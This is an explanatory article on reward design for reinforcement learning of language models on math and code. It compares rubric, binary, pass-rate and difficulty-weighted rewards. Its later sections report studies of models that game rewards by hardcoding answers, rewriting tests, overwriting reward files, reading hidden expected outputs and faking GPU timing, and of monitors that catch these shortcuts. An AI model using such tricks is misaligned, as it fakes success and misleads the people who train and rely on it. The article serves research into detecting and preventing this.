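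The proposed fix replaces the final-answer reward with a rubric score. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, with criteria that target the flaws in the table but allow any valid method. A four-billion-parameter judge, trained to reproduce Gemini's marks, then scores each rollout from 0 to 10. Among solutions with correct answers, the reasoning was flawed in 98.2% of those that scored 0 and 17.6% of those that scored 10. A policy could therefore still earn full marks for some unsound solutions.

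The researchers compared the two rewards using Verified Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% after training on final answers and 62.6% after training on rubrics. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gain is about eleven problems. Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more places to make a mistake.

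Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the judge's training examples and decided which final solutions counted as sound, so its decisions could be biased toward the model trained with its rubrics. A comparison with human experts makes this less likely. Gemini accepted only 9 of the 304 solutions that the experts considered flawed, and 8 of those 9 came from the model trained on final answers. It also rejected 93 of the 555 sound solutions, at similar rates for both models. Gemini's occasional acceptance of flawed solutions could still inflate both models' scores, because 1,024 attempts leave many chances for such an error.

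The 71% figure needs more caution because the researchers counted flaws only in solutions that Gemini had not given full marks on the rubric. They reasoned that the rubric reward could not address flaws in the others, so the figure leaves out any flaws the rubric missed. The experiment also does not show that the rubric format caused the gains, since a much stronger model supplied problem-specific guidance that the final-answer reward lacked. Some of the improvement may also come from exploration, because a mark out of ten can distinguish among failed attempts.

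### Whether final answers teach sound reasoning

Rewarding final answers does not always favour shortcuts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that it encourages correct reasoning on the training problems. If sound derivations reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, they earn more reward on average, even though no grader checks the reasoning. The paper re-examined trained models with a measure that counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and found that rewarding final answers can raise this score too, although not on every benchmark.

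A binary reward favours whichever route to the right answer succeeds more often. If a policy can derive the answer to a hard problem 10% of the time but recall it 30% of the time, the reward favours recall. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports results that fit this. A judge model rated the reasoning behind right answers lower on problems the policy seldom solved, and on one group of hard problems the reasoning barely improved during training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) identified tasks in which the written reasoning had little influence on the trained model's answer and gave little help in verifying it. On these tasks, models trained to answer directly came within about 5 percentage points, on average, of models trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning had an advantage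 of 18 points.

If the goal is a correct answer reached by sound reasoning, a binary reward for the final answer is also a proxy that a policy can exploit. A policy that recalls 60% of the answers scores higher than one that derives 50% of them, although the second is more likely to solve a problem whose answer has not been published. A trainer therefore has to choose between two kinds of reward that both have loopholes. To exploit a final-answer reward, a policy must at least produce the correct answer, which may be enough if only the answer matters. A policy can earn intermediate rewards without ever producing one. Intermediate rewards can also encourage wordiness. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models trained only on step rewards raised their accuracy from 33% to 64% but wrote wordier solutions than models trained on outcomes. Where a rubric prevents a policy from earning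 reward by recalling answers, it introduces an AI judge that the policy can learn to exploit.

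## Partial credit for passing some of the tests

Unit tests don't need an AI judge. A computer runs the program and checks its output, so the pass rate is measured accurately. But a program that passes 80% of the tests isn't necessarily closer to a solution than one that passes 20%, and a pass-rate reward treats it as if it were.

Suppose the four programs in a group pass 8, 5, 2 and 1 of a problem's ten tests, so their mean pass rate is 0.4.

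| Program | Tests passed | Pass rate minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search, too slow for large inputs | 8 | +0.4 | 1.46 |
| Rule of thumb that covers common cases | 5 | +0.1 | 0.37 |
| Sound algorithm with a small bug | 2 | −0.2 | −0.73 |
| Misreading of the problem | 1 | −0.3 | −1.10 |

The update makes brute-force search more likely and the sound algorithm less likely, although brute-force search can't lead to a full solution and the algorithm may need only a one-character fix. A small bug, such as starting a count at 1 instead of 0, can make nearly every output wrong, whereas a slow program fails only on large inputs. A binary reward would give all four programs zero and leave the policy unchanged, which is better in this case. If the bug affected only a few unusual inputs, the pass rate would favour the sound algorithm instead. The value of partial credit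 therefore depends on how often each situation arises in training.

### Binary and pass-rate rewards compared

Li and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled comparison, changing only the reward. They trained two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and an ordinary instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training set had 3,521 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. All three models trained with GRPO, and the DeepSeek model also trained with RLOO.

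The table gives results on 403 held-out problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
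| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Pass@1 is nearly the same under both rewards, except for Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward leads by about two percentage points. At pass@16, the binary reward leads slightly in all four rows. In the first row, the model trained on the binary reward solved 231 of the 403 problems at least once, and the one trained on the pass rate solved 224. Fifteen problems were solved only by the binary-reward model and eight only by the pass-rate model. A fair coin tossed 23 times would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. The lead in all four rows is more suggestive of a real difference, although the rows share their test problems and Li and colleagues do not report repeat runs. The results are good evidence that rewarding the pass rate did not help, but weak evidence that it did harm.

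Rewarding the pass rate sped up early learning, mainly under GRPO, but the binary reward caught up. Partial credit also didn't help with the hardest training problems, where it should matter most. After GRPO training, both versions of the DeepSeek model could solve 2,650 of the training problems and neither could solve 774. Only the version trained with the binary reward could solve another 52, and only the version trained with the pass rate could solve another 45.

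Li and colleagues also tried two refinements on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight, an idea they took from MiMo, a reasoning model by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. They labelled each test easy, medium or hard according to how often three models, including the DeepSeek 7B model, passed it. Pass@1 was 40.4% and pass@16 was 55.3%, no better than with the plain pass rate. Xiaomi has not published enough detail for an exact copy, so this result is only weak evidence about MiMo's own reward. The other refinement used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. Pass@1 was 40.6% and pass@16 was 57.8%, practically the same as with the binary reward throughout.

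### Signals that pull against each other

Li and colleagues found that programs often passed only some of the tests, so the pass rate gave information that a binary reward would not. In groups where the scores differed at all, 47.2% of scores lay strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of these groups had at least three different scores.

Since the signal was plentiful, they tested whether it moved the model toward correct programs. Using a checkpoint from early in training, they found 392 problems where none of the model's 16 programs passed every test but the stronger DeepSeek-R1 could write one that did. For each problem, they applied one small GRPO update based on the 16 pass rates and checked whether it made DeepSeek-R1's solution more likely. The changes in likelihood clustered tightly around zero. When they added a rewritten copy of the solution to the group and gave it a reward of 1,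 the solution became noticeably more likely under either reward.

That second result is unsurprising, since training on a close paraphrase of a text should make the text more likely. The probe also tracks only one solution, so it could miss an update that moves the model towards a different correct program. The binary reward has exactly zero effect on these groups, so an effect near zero is no worse. The probe helps explain why the pass rate brought no lasting gain, but it does not show that the reward moves the model away from correct programs.

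The total was small partly because the updates from different programs in a group offset each other. The researchers applied the update from one program at a time in 20 randomly chosen groups. In many of these groups, some programs' updates made the solution more likely and others made it less likely.

To classify the failed programs, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each one with the solution. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the solution and a small patch could plausibly fix it, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on guesswork that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow. Both kinds were present for 318 of the 392 problems. For 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. For 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a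 negative one, as in the group of four above.

The 57.4% depends heavily on the judge and the prompt. With GPT-5.4 in place of DeepSeek-R1, the figure fell to between 21.5% and 26.6%, depending on the prompt. With DeepSeek-R1, it was 41.9% when the prompt left out how many tests each program had passed, and 21.7% when the prompt required strong evidence to call a program harmful. The 36.5% varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4% across all the judges and prompts. Both measures count a different algorithm as harmful even if it could lead to a correct program.

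In the other 63.5% of mixed groups, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one. The pass rate tracks progress, though noisily, which fits the finding that rewarding it makes little difference in the end.

### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

Some of this noise comes from the tests. *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a test easy if more than 80% of the current model's programs pass it. Before any training, easy tests made up more than half of the tests for 69% of problems in CodeContests and 67% in PrimeIntellect, two collections of competition problems. They made up more than 90% of the tests for 58% and 57% of problems, respectively. The pass rate on such a problem mainly measures how reliably a program passes tests that most programs pass.

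The obvious remedy is to give hard tests more weight. If ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass a test, the trainer could give the test a weight of

w = e^(−2ρ)

which is 1 for a test that no program passes and about 0.135 for one that every program passes. But a large enough number of easy tests can still swamp a few hard ones. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias, and they derive a condition for it.

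The group's average reward, which serves as the baseline for the advantages, is the sum of w × ρ over all tests. Pick any threshold ε and call a test easy if ρ is at least ε and hard otherwise. Every easy test then adds at least ε × W_min to the average, and every hard test adds at most ε × W_max, where W_min and W_max are the smallest and largest weights. Subtracting the hard tests' total from the easy tests' total gives

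difference ≥ ε × (W_min × number of easy tests − W_max × number of hard tests)

With the weights above, W_max is at most e² (about 7.4) times W_min. Easy tests therefore contribute more to the baseline than hard ones whenever easy tests outnumber hard ones by more than 7.4 to 1, as they do on many problems.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by also dividing each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate. Tests count for less in that number the further their pass rates are from the pass rate of the test being weighted. In one of their examples, 95% of programs pass each of a problem's 100 easy tests, and 20% pass each of its ten hard tests. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones.

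| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty weights | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| Difficulty weights with the correction | 0.14 | 0.41 |

With difficulty weights alone, A still scores higher. After the correction, the 100 easy tests are worth 0.15 in total and the ten hard ones 0.67, so B scores higher.

Training can make the better of two programs less likely even when that program scores higher. Suppose the problem has only one hard test, A and B both pass 90 of the easy tests, and B also passes the hard one. Under plain difficulty weights, B scores 0.67 more than A but 0.21 below the group's average, because the average program passes 95 easy tests. Training would therefore make B less likely, even though it passed a test that four in five programs fail. With the correction, B scores 0.53 above average.

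The correction works only if passing a test that few programs pass is a sign of progress. But few programs may pass a test because its expected answer is wrong, and the reward then favours programs that make the same mistake.

It also rewards a near miss almost as much as a full solution. In the last example, B earns 0.81 and a program that passes every test earns 0.82. VeRPO therefore adds a second reward, given only for a full solution. This reward is 0.95 if the model solves the problem at the first attempt and slightly less if it needs several, so a first-attempt solution earns 1.77 in total, while B still earns 0.81.

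### What the weights and the binary reward each contribute

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems from TACO, another competition collection, and tested it on six benchmarks. With a single attempt at each problem, VeRPO beat GRPO with a binary reward by an average of 1.26 percentage points. It beat AceCoder, which takes its scores from a learned reward model, by 2.18 points. When the model could revise its program after seeing test results, for up to four attempts in all, VeRPO led the binary reward by 3.13 points on average and by 8.83 on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The AceCoder run in this setting collapsed after about 190 steps. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeRPO's average lead over the binary reward was 3.53 points. During training, the binary reward left 60% to 70% of groups without a signal, compared with fewer than 25% under VeRPO.

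The researchers also trained versions with parts removed or replaced, all in the four-attempt setting. The middle column shows the average of the five benchmark scores they reported for each version.

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 51.5% | 31.6% |
| Binary, VeRPO's settings | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Pass rate | 51.5% | 33.4% |
| Difficulty weights | 51.7% | 35.2% |
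| Corrected weights | 53.7% | 37.6% |
| Binary plus pass rate | 53.1% | 35.8% |
| Binary plus difficulty weights | 52.0% | 35.1% |
| Binary plus corrected weights (VeRPO) | 55.0% | 40.4% |

The first two rows differ because VeRPO does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation and gives slightly more reward to solutions that take fewer attempts. Neither change is partial credit, but together they account for about three of the 8.8 points gained on Codeforces, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Compared with that row, using the pass rate alone lowers scores by a point on average, and adding the pass rate to the binary reward raises them by about half a point. Difficulty weights without the correction do not help in either form.

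The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Li and colleagues also found no lasting benefit from the plain pass rate or from a difficulty-weighted version. They did not try the density correction, which seems to be the part that matters. Corrected weights beat the fairer baseline by 1.1 points without a binary reward and by 2.4 with one. Since the table gives one figure per version with no margin of error, the half-point differences could easily be due to chance.

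Much of VeRPO's advantage may also come from revising programs rather than writing better first attempts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, quote VeRPO's LiveCodeBench results for each attempt. After training with several attempts per problem, the model scored 29.1% on its first program, only 0.7 percentage points more than the version trained with the binary reward. By the fourth program, the gap was 2.6 points (33.1% against 30.5%).

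Chen and colleagues' reward adds a bonus for passing more tests than the earlier programs did, and a penalty for passing fewer. Their model reached 34.9% on its fourth program. They kept only training examples in which the model that generated them had found a full solution at some point, so their result does not show whether the reward helps on problems that a model cannot solve at all.

### Comparisons that favour partial credit

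Other teams have found that partial credit beats a binary reward even without a density correction. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a model trained on the pass rate scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 59.2% for one trained on the binary reward. The paper attributes the difference to steadier training, since a binary reward fluctuates widely early on, when few programs pass every test.

A larger gap appears in work by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, who trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to revise its own programs. Their reward runs the tests in a fixed order and counts only those a program passes before its first failure. If a program passes k tests in a row out of n, it earns

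r = (k / n)²

A program that passes the first 50 of 100 tests and fails the next one earns 0.25. A program that fails the first test earns nothing, even if it would pass the other 99. The researchers compared this reward with linear and binary versions on the same training data. The table gives the model's accuracy on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, with one attempt per problem.

| Reward | October 2024 to January 2025 | January to March 2025 |
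|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Binary | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Fu and colleagues argue that squaring the fraction of tests passed discourages the model from settling for passing only the early tests. Squaring does shrink the reward for an incomplete program. One that passes the first 80% of the tests earns 0.64 instead of 0.8, and one that passes the first 20% earns 0.04 instead of 0.2. But squaring cannot explain why the linear reward also beat the binary one by four points or more.

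Harder training problems may explain this. For part of the data, the model had to repair programs it had just got wrong, and the binary reward barely improved the model, as one would expect if most groups contained no success. Fu and colleagues note that the model rarely corrected a wrong program when it had to recheck it without being told it was wrong. They did not measure how many groups had no signal, so this explanation remains a guess.

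Difficulty also partly explains why Sun and colleagues needed a warm-up with the pass rate and Li and colleagues did not. Sun's model had never solved any of its puzzles. The DeepSeek model in Li's experiments could solve 2,702 of the 3,521 training problems after training with the binary reward alone, so a warm-up had little to add.

Difficulty alone cannot explain why the results differ, because partial credit did not help Li's models solve the hard problems in their training set either. Sun's puzzles also all belonged to one family, so partial credit on any puzzle could teach the model the instructions it needed for the others, and the first full solution to one would help with all of them. The problems Li's models failed to solve probably had much less in common, so progress on one would not carry over to the next. Neither team tested this explanation. A direct test would be to repeat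 the comparison on a family of unsolved problems and on an equally hard mixture of unrelated ones.

The experiments also differ in whether they combine partial credit with a binary reward. Sun's model stopped improving when rewarded only for its pass rate, and it mastered the puzzles only after a switch to the binary reward. VeRPO uses both from the start, and removing the binary reward lowered its results by 1.3 points on average. In Fu's experiments, partial credit worked without a separate binary reward, although a program still had to pass every test to earn the maximum. A separate binary reward seems useful but not always necessary, and the plain pass rate has the weakest record when training relies on it to the end.

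Many developers have chosen partial credit without publishing a comparison. Li and colleagues report that two other training methods for code, PRIME and CURE, used the plain pass rate without studying its effect separately, and that Xiaomi evaluated MiMo's weighted version only briefly. Fu and colleagues say pass-or-fail rewards are usual for competition problems, where contestants typically score only if they pass every test.

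### Tests for separate requirements

In a competition problem, all the tests run the same algorithm on different inputs, so the number passed can be a poor measure of how much of the algorithm is right. Tests of a software feature often check different requirements, so a program that passes more of them usually implements more of the feature.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used partial credit for work of this kind. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks that experts had written for their company, Surge AI. In 1,000 of these tasks, the model had to change an existing codebase. Hidden tests checked the requested change, and other tests checked that everything else still worked. The reward was

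r = (share of tests for the new behaviour passed) × (1 if every test of existing behaviour passes, otherwise 0)

A rollout that meets 3 of 12 new requirements, with one test each, earns 0.25. One that meets all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing functions earns nothing. If breaking existing functions did not reduce the reward to zero, the model could earn more by damaging an old feature to add several new ones. The other 700 tasks had no existing behaviour to protect, so their reward was the share of checks passed.

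The second factor brings back some of the sparsity that partial credit is meant to remove, since every rollout that breaks something gets the same zero. This may matter little in practice. Before training, the model failed 83 of 113 tasks on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing codebases. In 84% of those failures, it left all existing behaviour intact, and the median failure passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything but defined two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. A binary reward would have given this program zero, the same as an empty file. The pass rate is still an inexact measure of progress, because this mistake caused 16 test failures and a different mistake might have caused only one.

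Training raised the model's score on DeepSWE from 31.0% to 43.4%, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 67.4% to 82.0%. Scores on the four other benchmarks rose too. But Mehta and colleagues did not report a run with a binary reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from partial credit and how much from the tasks.

### Credit for running, printing or resembling a reference

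If a model rarely passes even one test, the pass rate is as sparse as a binary reward. Some trainers therefore reward milestones that come before the first passed test. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, looked at how programs by small code models failed on competition problems and found that about a quarter of the failures printed nothing. Some of these programs had computed a value and never output it. The researchers built a ladder of rewards:

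| Milestone | Score |
|---|---|
| Valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without crashing | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

This scoring scheme gives the most credit for the steps that are easiest to fake. A program that only prints a zero scores at least 0.6, while a nearly finished solution that crashes scores 0.2. The full reward gives this score a weight of 0.6 and a security scan a weight of 0.4. Since the one-line program contains nothing insecure, it receives at least 0.76 out of a possible 1.

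The experiment was too small to show whether a model would exploit this. On 20 test problems, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60% in the best run and fell to 15% and 25% in two others. Across all the runs, only one program passed a test. Sijwali and Saha call the work a pilot and list comparing it with a binary reward among the next steps.

Milestones have an advantage over test results because a checker can often locate the error in a program. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, used a syntax checker and a linter, a tool that looks for likely mistakes without running the code. Their method penalizes the tokens responsible for any fault these tools find. A failed unit test does not identify a line, so the method spreads that penalty evenly over the code. On MBPP,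 a set of basic Python exercises, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 46.0% to 65.3%. The reward also included unit tests and a score for how data flows through the program, and the researchers did not test the parts separately.

In their experiment with robot-control programs, 77 of the model's 80 programs failed with Python errors before training, and the other three broke the rules of the simulated environment. After training, only 11 had Python errors, but 28 broke the simulator's rules, 27 ran without completing the task and 14 succeeded. Avoiding Python errors was a milestone that every successful program had to reach, but 55 of the 69 programs that reached it still failed, so a trainer who watched only the Python errors would have greatly overestimated the progress.

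A reward can also measure how closely the model's code matches a known solution. SWE-RL, a 2025 method cited by Mehta and colleagues, scores a proposed change to a codebase by its similarity to the project developers' own change. This doesn't require running the code, which is useful when a project is hard to set up, and nearly every attempt gets a different score. But a correct repair that takes another approach can score poorly, and a copy of the developers' change with one wrong comparison sign gets almost full marks.

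## Passing tests without solving the task

A brute-force program that passes most of its tests is at least an attempt at the problem, but programs can also earn test credit without a real attempt. How much they earn depends on the reward. Suppose a problem has ten tests, the model can see three of them, and the correct output is 0 for four of the ten.

| Trick | Pass-rate reward | Binary reward |
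|---|---|---|
| Storing the answers to the three visible tests | 0.3 | 0 |
| Printing 0 whatever the input | 0.4 | 0 |
| Replacing the testing code with code that always reports success | 1 | 1 |
| Submitting a wrong program that all ten tests happen to accept | 1 | 1 |

The first two tricks usually increase the reward only under partial credit, although stored answers also get full marks under a binary reward if the model can see every test. Tampering with the grader and exploiting weak tests usually get full marks, so a binary reward doesn't protect against them.

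*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how often finished coding agents use such tricks. Each agent got 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, along with the testing script and most of the test cases, which it could edit. Outright cheating was rare on the 145 problems with fair tests. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hardcoded answers on 2.1% of them, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did so on 0.7%. Guessing was more common. On 20.7% of the problems, Claude Code wrote a program that exploited some pattern in the answers. One such program searched exhaustively for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. Of these 30 programs, 24 failed at least one visible test. A binary reward would have given those 24 nothing, while a pass-rate reward would have given them credit for every test they passed by guessing. Three others passed every test, including some the agent could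 not see, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

The agents stored answers far more often on the other nine problems, where the tests were faulty or rejected valid answers. One problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex stored answers on four of these nine problems. If a training set contains such problems, cheating may be almost the only way to earn a reward on them.

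Tampering can also bring partial credit. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) lists attacks that worked on early versions of its graders. In one, a background process overwrote the file that held the reward with a 1. In another, a program found the expected outputs on disk and read them, passing 62 of 133 cases. The benchmark gives a reward only when every check passes, so reading the outputs would have received nothing, but a pass-rate reward would have given it 0.47. The graders now run submitted code under an account that cannot write the reward or read the expected outputs.

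### Whether partial credit makes cheating more common

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared rewarding a model only for passing every test with rewarding it in proportion to the number passed. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, and left a loophole that let the model earn full reward by redefining the function that ran the tests. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

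In this experiment, partial credit did not make cheating more common. Cheating took over slightly later with partial credit than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the models ended up cheating at nearly the same level. Models trained with partial credit could also solve slightly more problems honestly.

The cheat appeared about equally early under both rewards but spread more slowly with partial credit. Wong and colleagues attribute the slower spread to the smaller average advantage of the first 50 cheats. Suppose one program in a group of 16 cheats and the other 15 fail without cheating. Under a binary reward, the cheat's advantage is 3.87. With partial credit, it falls to 2.62 if five of the failures pass 20% of the tests, five pass 40% and five pass 60%.

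Wong and colleagues think the cause is probably the higher average reward in the group. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the cheat's advantage would still be 3.87 if all 15 failures passed the same share of the tests. It falls only because the honest failures pass different shares. This reduction also shrinks as cheating spreads. Once half the group cheats, each cheat has an advantage of 1 under the binary reward and about 0.95 under partial credit, if the honest half has a similar spread of scores. That fits the finding that the two kinds of run had nearly the same results by the end.

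*Kevin* (2025), a report on training models to write fast programs for graphics chips, gives a similar explanation of why weak models cheat. When a small model could not write any correct programs, the programs that cheated were probably the only ones to earn a positive reward, and GRPO's normalization reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a more capable starting model, which also cheated, but more subtly.

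The comparison by Wong and colleagues covers one small model and one cheat, which earns full marks under either reward. It does not cover stored answers or constant guesses, for which partial credit creates an incentive that a binary reward does not. In the example with ten tests, printing 0 earns 0.4, so it gets a positive advantage only in groups that average less than 0.4. Constant guesses are therefore likely to spread mainly on problems the model is bad at, which are the ones partial credit is supposed to help with.

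### Test reward and true correctness

In most training runs, nobody knows how many of the rewarded programs are correct. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a computer can check this. The model has to combine given numbers, using each once, into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another with the test, and it can edit both. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model could cheat by changing the target to 15 and submitting 3 + 5 + 7.

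During training, the model received a reward for passing the test and a basic reward for using the right format. A second check, not used in training, compared the expression with the original puzzle. The difference between the test results and the second check's results gives an exact count of the cheating.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, six got better at the puzzles without learning to cheat, and the other two learned to cheat. One of those two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated on about 60% of puzzles by the end of training, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

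The results changed when the models first imitated worked examples. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common, kept only the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and those cheats also passed. They made up 1.2% of the data, fewer than 200 examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated under reinforcement learning alone, now cheated on 96% of puzzles, nearly always by rewriting the test to return "True". Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after the same preparation, and two smaller models cheated on fewer than 20% of puzzles.

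Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of cheats among 2,000 examples. In all three small models they tested, cheating increased more slowly at 5% than at 10% or 20%. As cheating increased, genuine performance levelled off or fell, so some models stopped solving puzzles they could solve before. The test reward was binary in all these runs, so models can learn to cheat to this extent without partial credit.

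### How often training sets accept wrong code

Khalifa and colleagues left their loophole open on purpose. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong code that ordinary tests had accepted in published training data. The main dataset holds 5,016 records of an AI agent repairing software. The dataset's creators kept each record because the agent's patch passed the tests, and they used the records to fine-tune a coding model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The tests therefore served as a binary reward, even though the model was trained by imitation and not reinforcement learning.

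Rajan ran 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix and compared each one's behavior with that of the fix on the same inputs. The behavior differed on at least one input for 60.7% of patches, and on an input that the task description covers for 19.4% (169 patches). The second figure is an upper bound on how many of these patches were wrong, because some differences, such as the order of items in a list, do not matter. An AI reviewer judged 60 of the 169 patches (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second AI reviewer agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong. No person checked these labels. In another public training set, R2E-Gym, 16.7% of patches behaved differently from the fix on an input that the task description covers, and the first reviewer judged 5.4% to be wrong.

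Some of the wrong patches that weak tests reward look like cheating. One checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table. Others are just incomplete, such as a patch that made a program load only 400 of its 589 modules for reading different languages.

How easily a model can pass tests without solving the task also depends on the model. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the problem, the model succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The later Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. Tests that are adequate for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor. How much harm this does in training is less clear. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on basic Python exercises in which leaky tests changed the score on held-out problems by only 0.20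 points.

Passing tests also doesn't show whether an agent worked out a patch or copied it. The Qwen Team (2026) studied this problem in *The Verification Horizon* using Qwen-Turbo, a model they trained on software repairs with a binary reward. They had already closed the obvious loopholes by deleting later changes from each project's history and cutting off internet access where the task did not need it. An automated review then recorded which shortcuts the agent tried and how often rollouts with each shortcut passed the tests.

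| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
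| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

After the hardening, most shortcuts were associated with below-average success rates, while retrieving a ready-made solution was associated with a rate 12 percentage points above average. These are only correlations. An agent may start tampering when a task is too hard for it, and its success rate would then be low even if tampering helped.

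The team then added a monitor to the training, which checked the log of everything the agent did and penalized shortcuts on a list that the team kept expanding. On three benchmarks, the average share of rollouts that passed the tests with a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a trainer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. The true improvement may be smaller than these figures, because the same monitor was used to classify the passes, and any pass with a shortcut it missed was counted as legitimate.

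### Speed as a graded reward

A cheat can't earn more than 1 under a pass-rate reward, and an honest solution can earn as much. Rewards for speed have no such ceiling. Trainers use them for GPU kernels, small programs that carry out an operation such as multiplying matrices on a graphics chip. The usual benchmark, KernelBench, has 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and asks for faster versions. If a new program's output is correct, its reward is typically

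r = (running time of the reference) / (running time of the new program)

so that a program twice as fast as the reference earns 2.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward of this kind. The abstract of the first version reported an average speedup of 17.7 times and a maximum of 449 times. In comments on the paper's Hugging Face page, an outside programmer reported serious timing errors. After correcting for these errors and for features that PyTorch already offers, the programmer found speedups below 1.5 times on five randomly chosen problems.

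According to the revised paper, a graphics chip can process several queues of work at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. Of the 250 generated programs, 82 moved work to other queues, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. The developers changed the timer to wait for every queue. The corrected average is 3.12 and the median is 1.42. The model had also learned to reduce the size of the task, and to return an object that did its calculation only when the grader inspected it, after the timer had stopped.

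Under GRPO, one false speed measurement can distort the advantages of every program in a group. Suppose three legitimate programs run at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 times the reference speed, and a fourth appears to run at 18 times. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, and the best legitimate program gets −0.55. If the fourth had run at 1.0, the best legitimate program would have got 1.63. *CUDA-L1* limits normalized rewards to 1.5, but here that would only reduce the fourth program's advantage from 1.73 to 1.5. Training would still make the best legitimate program less likely.

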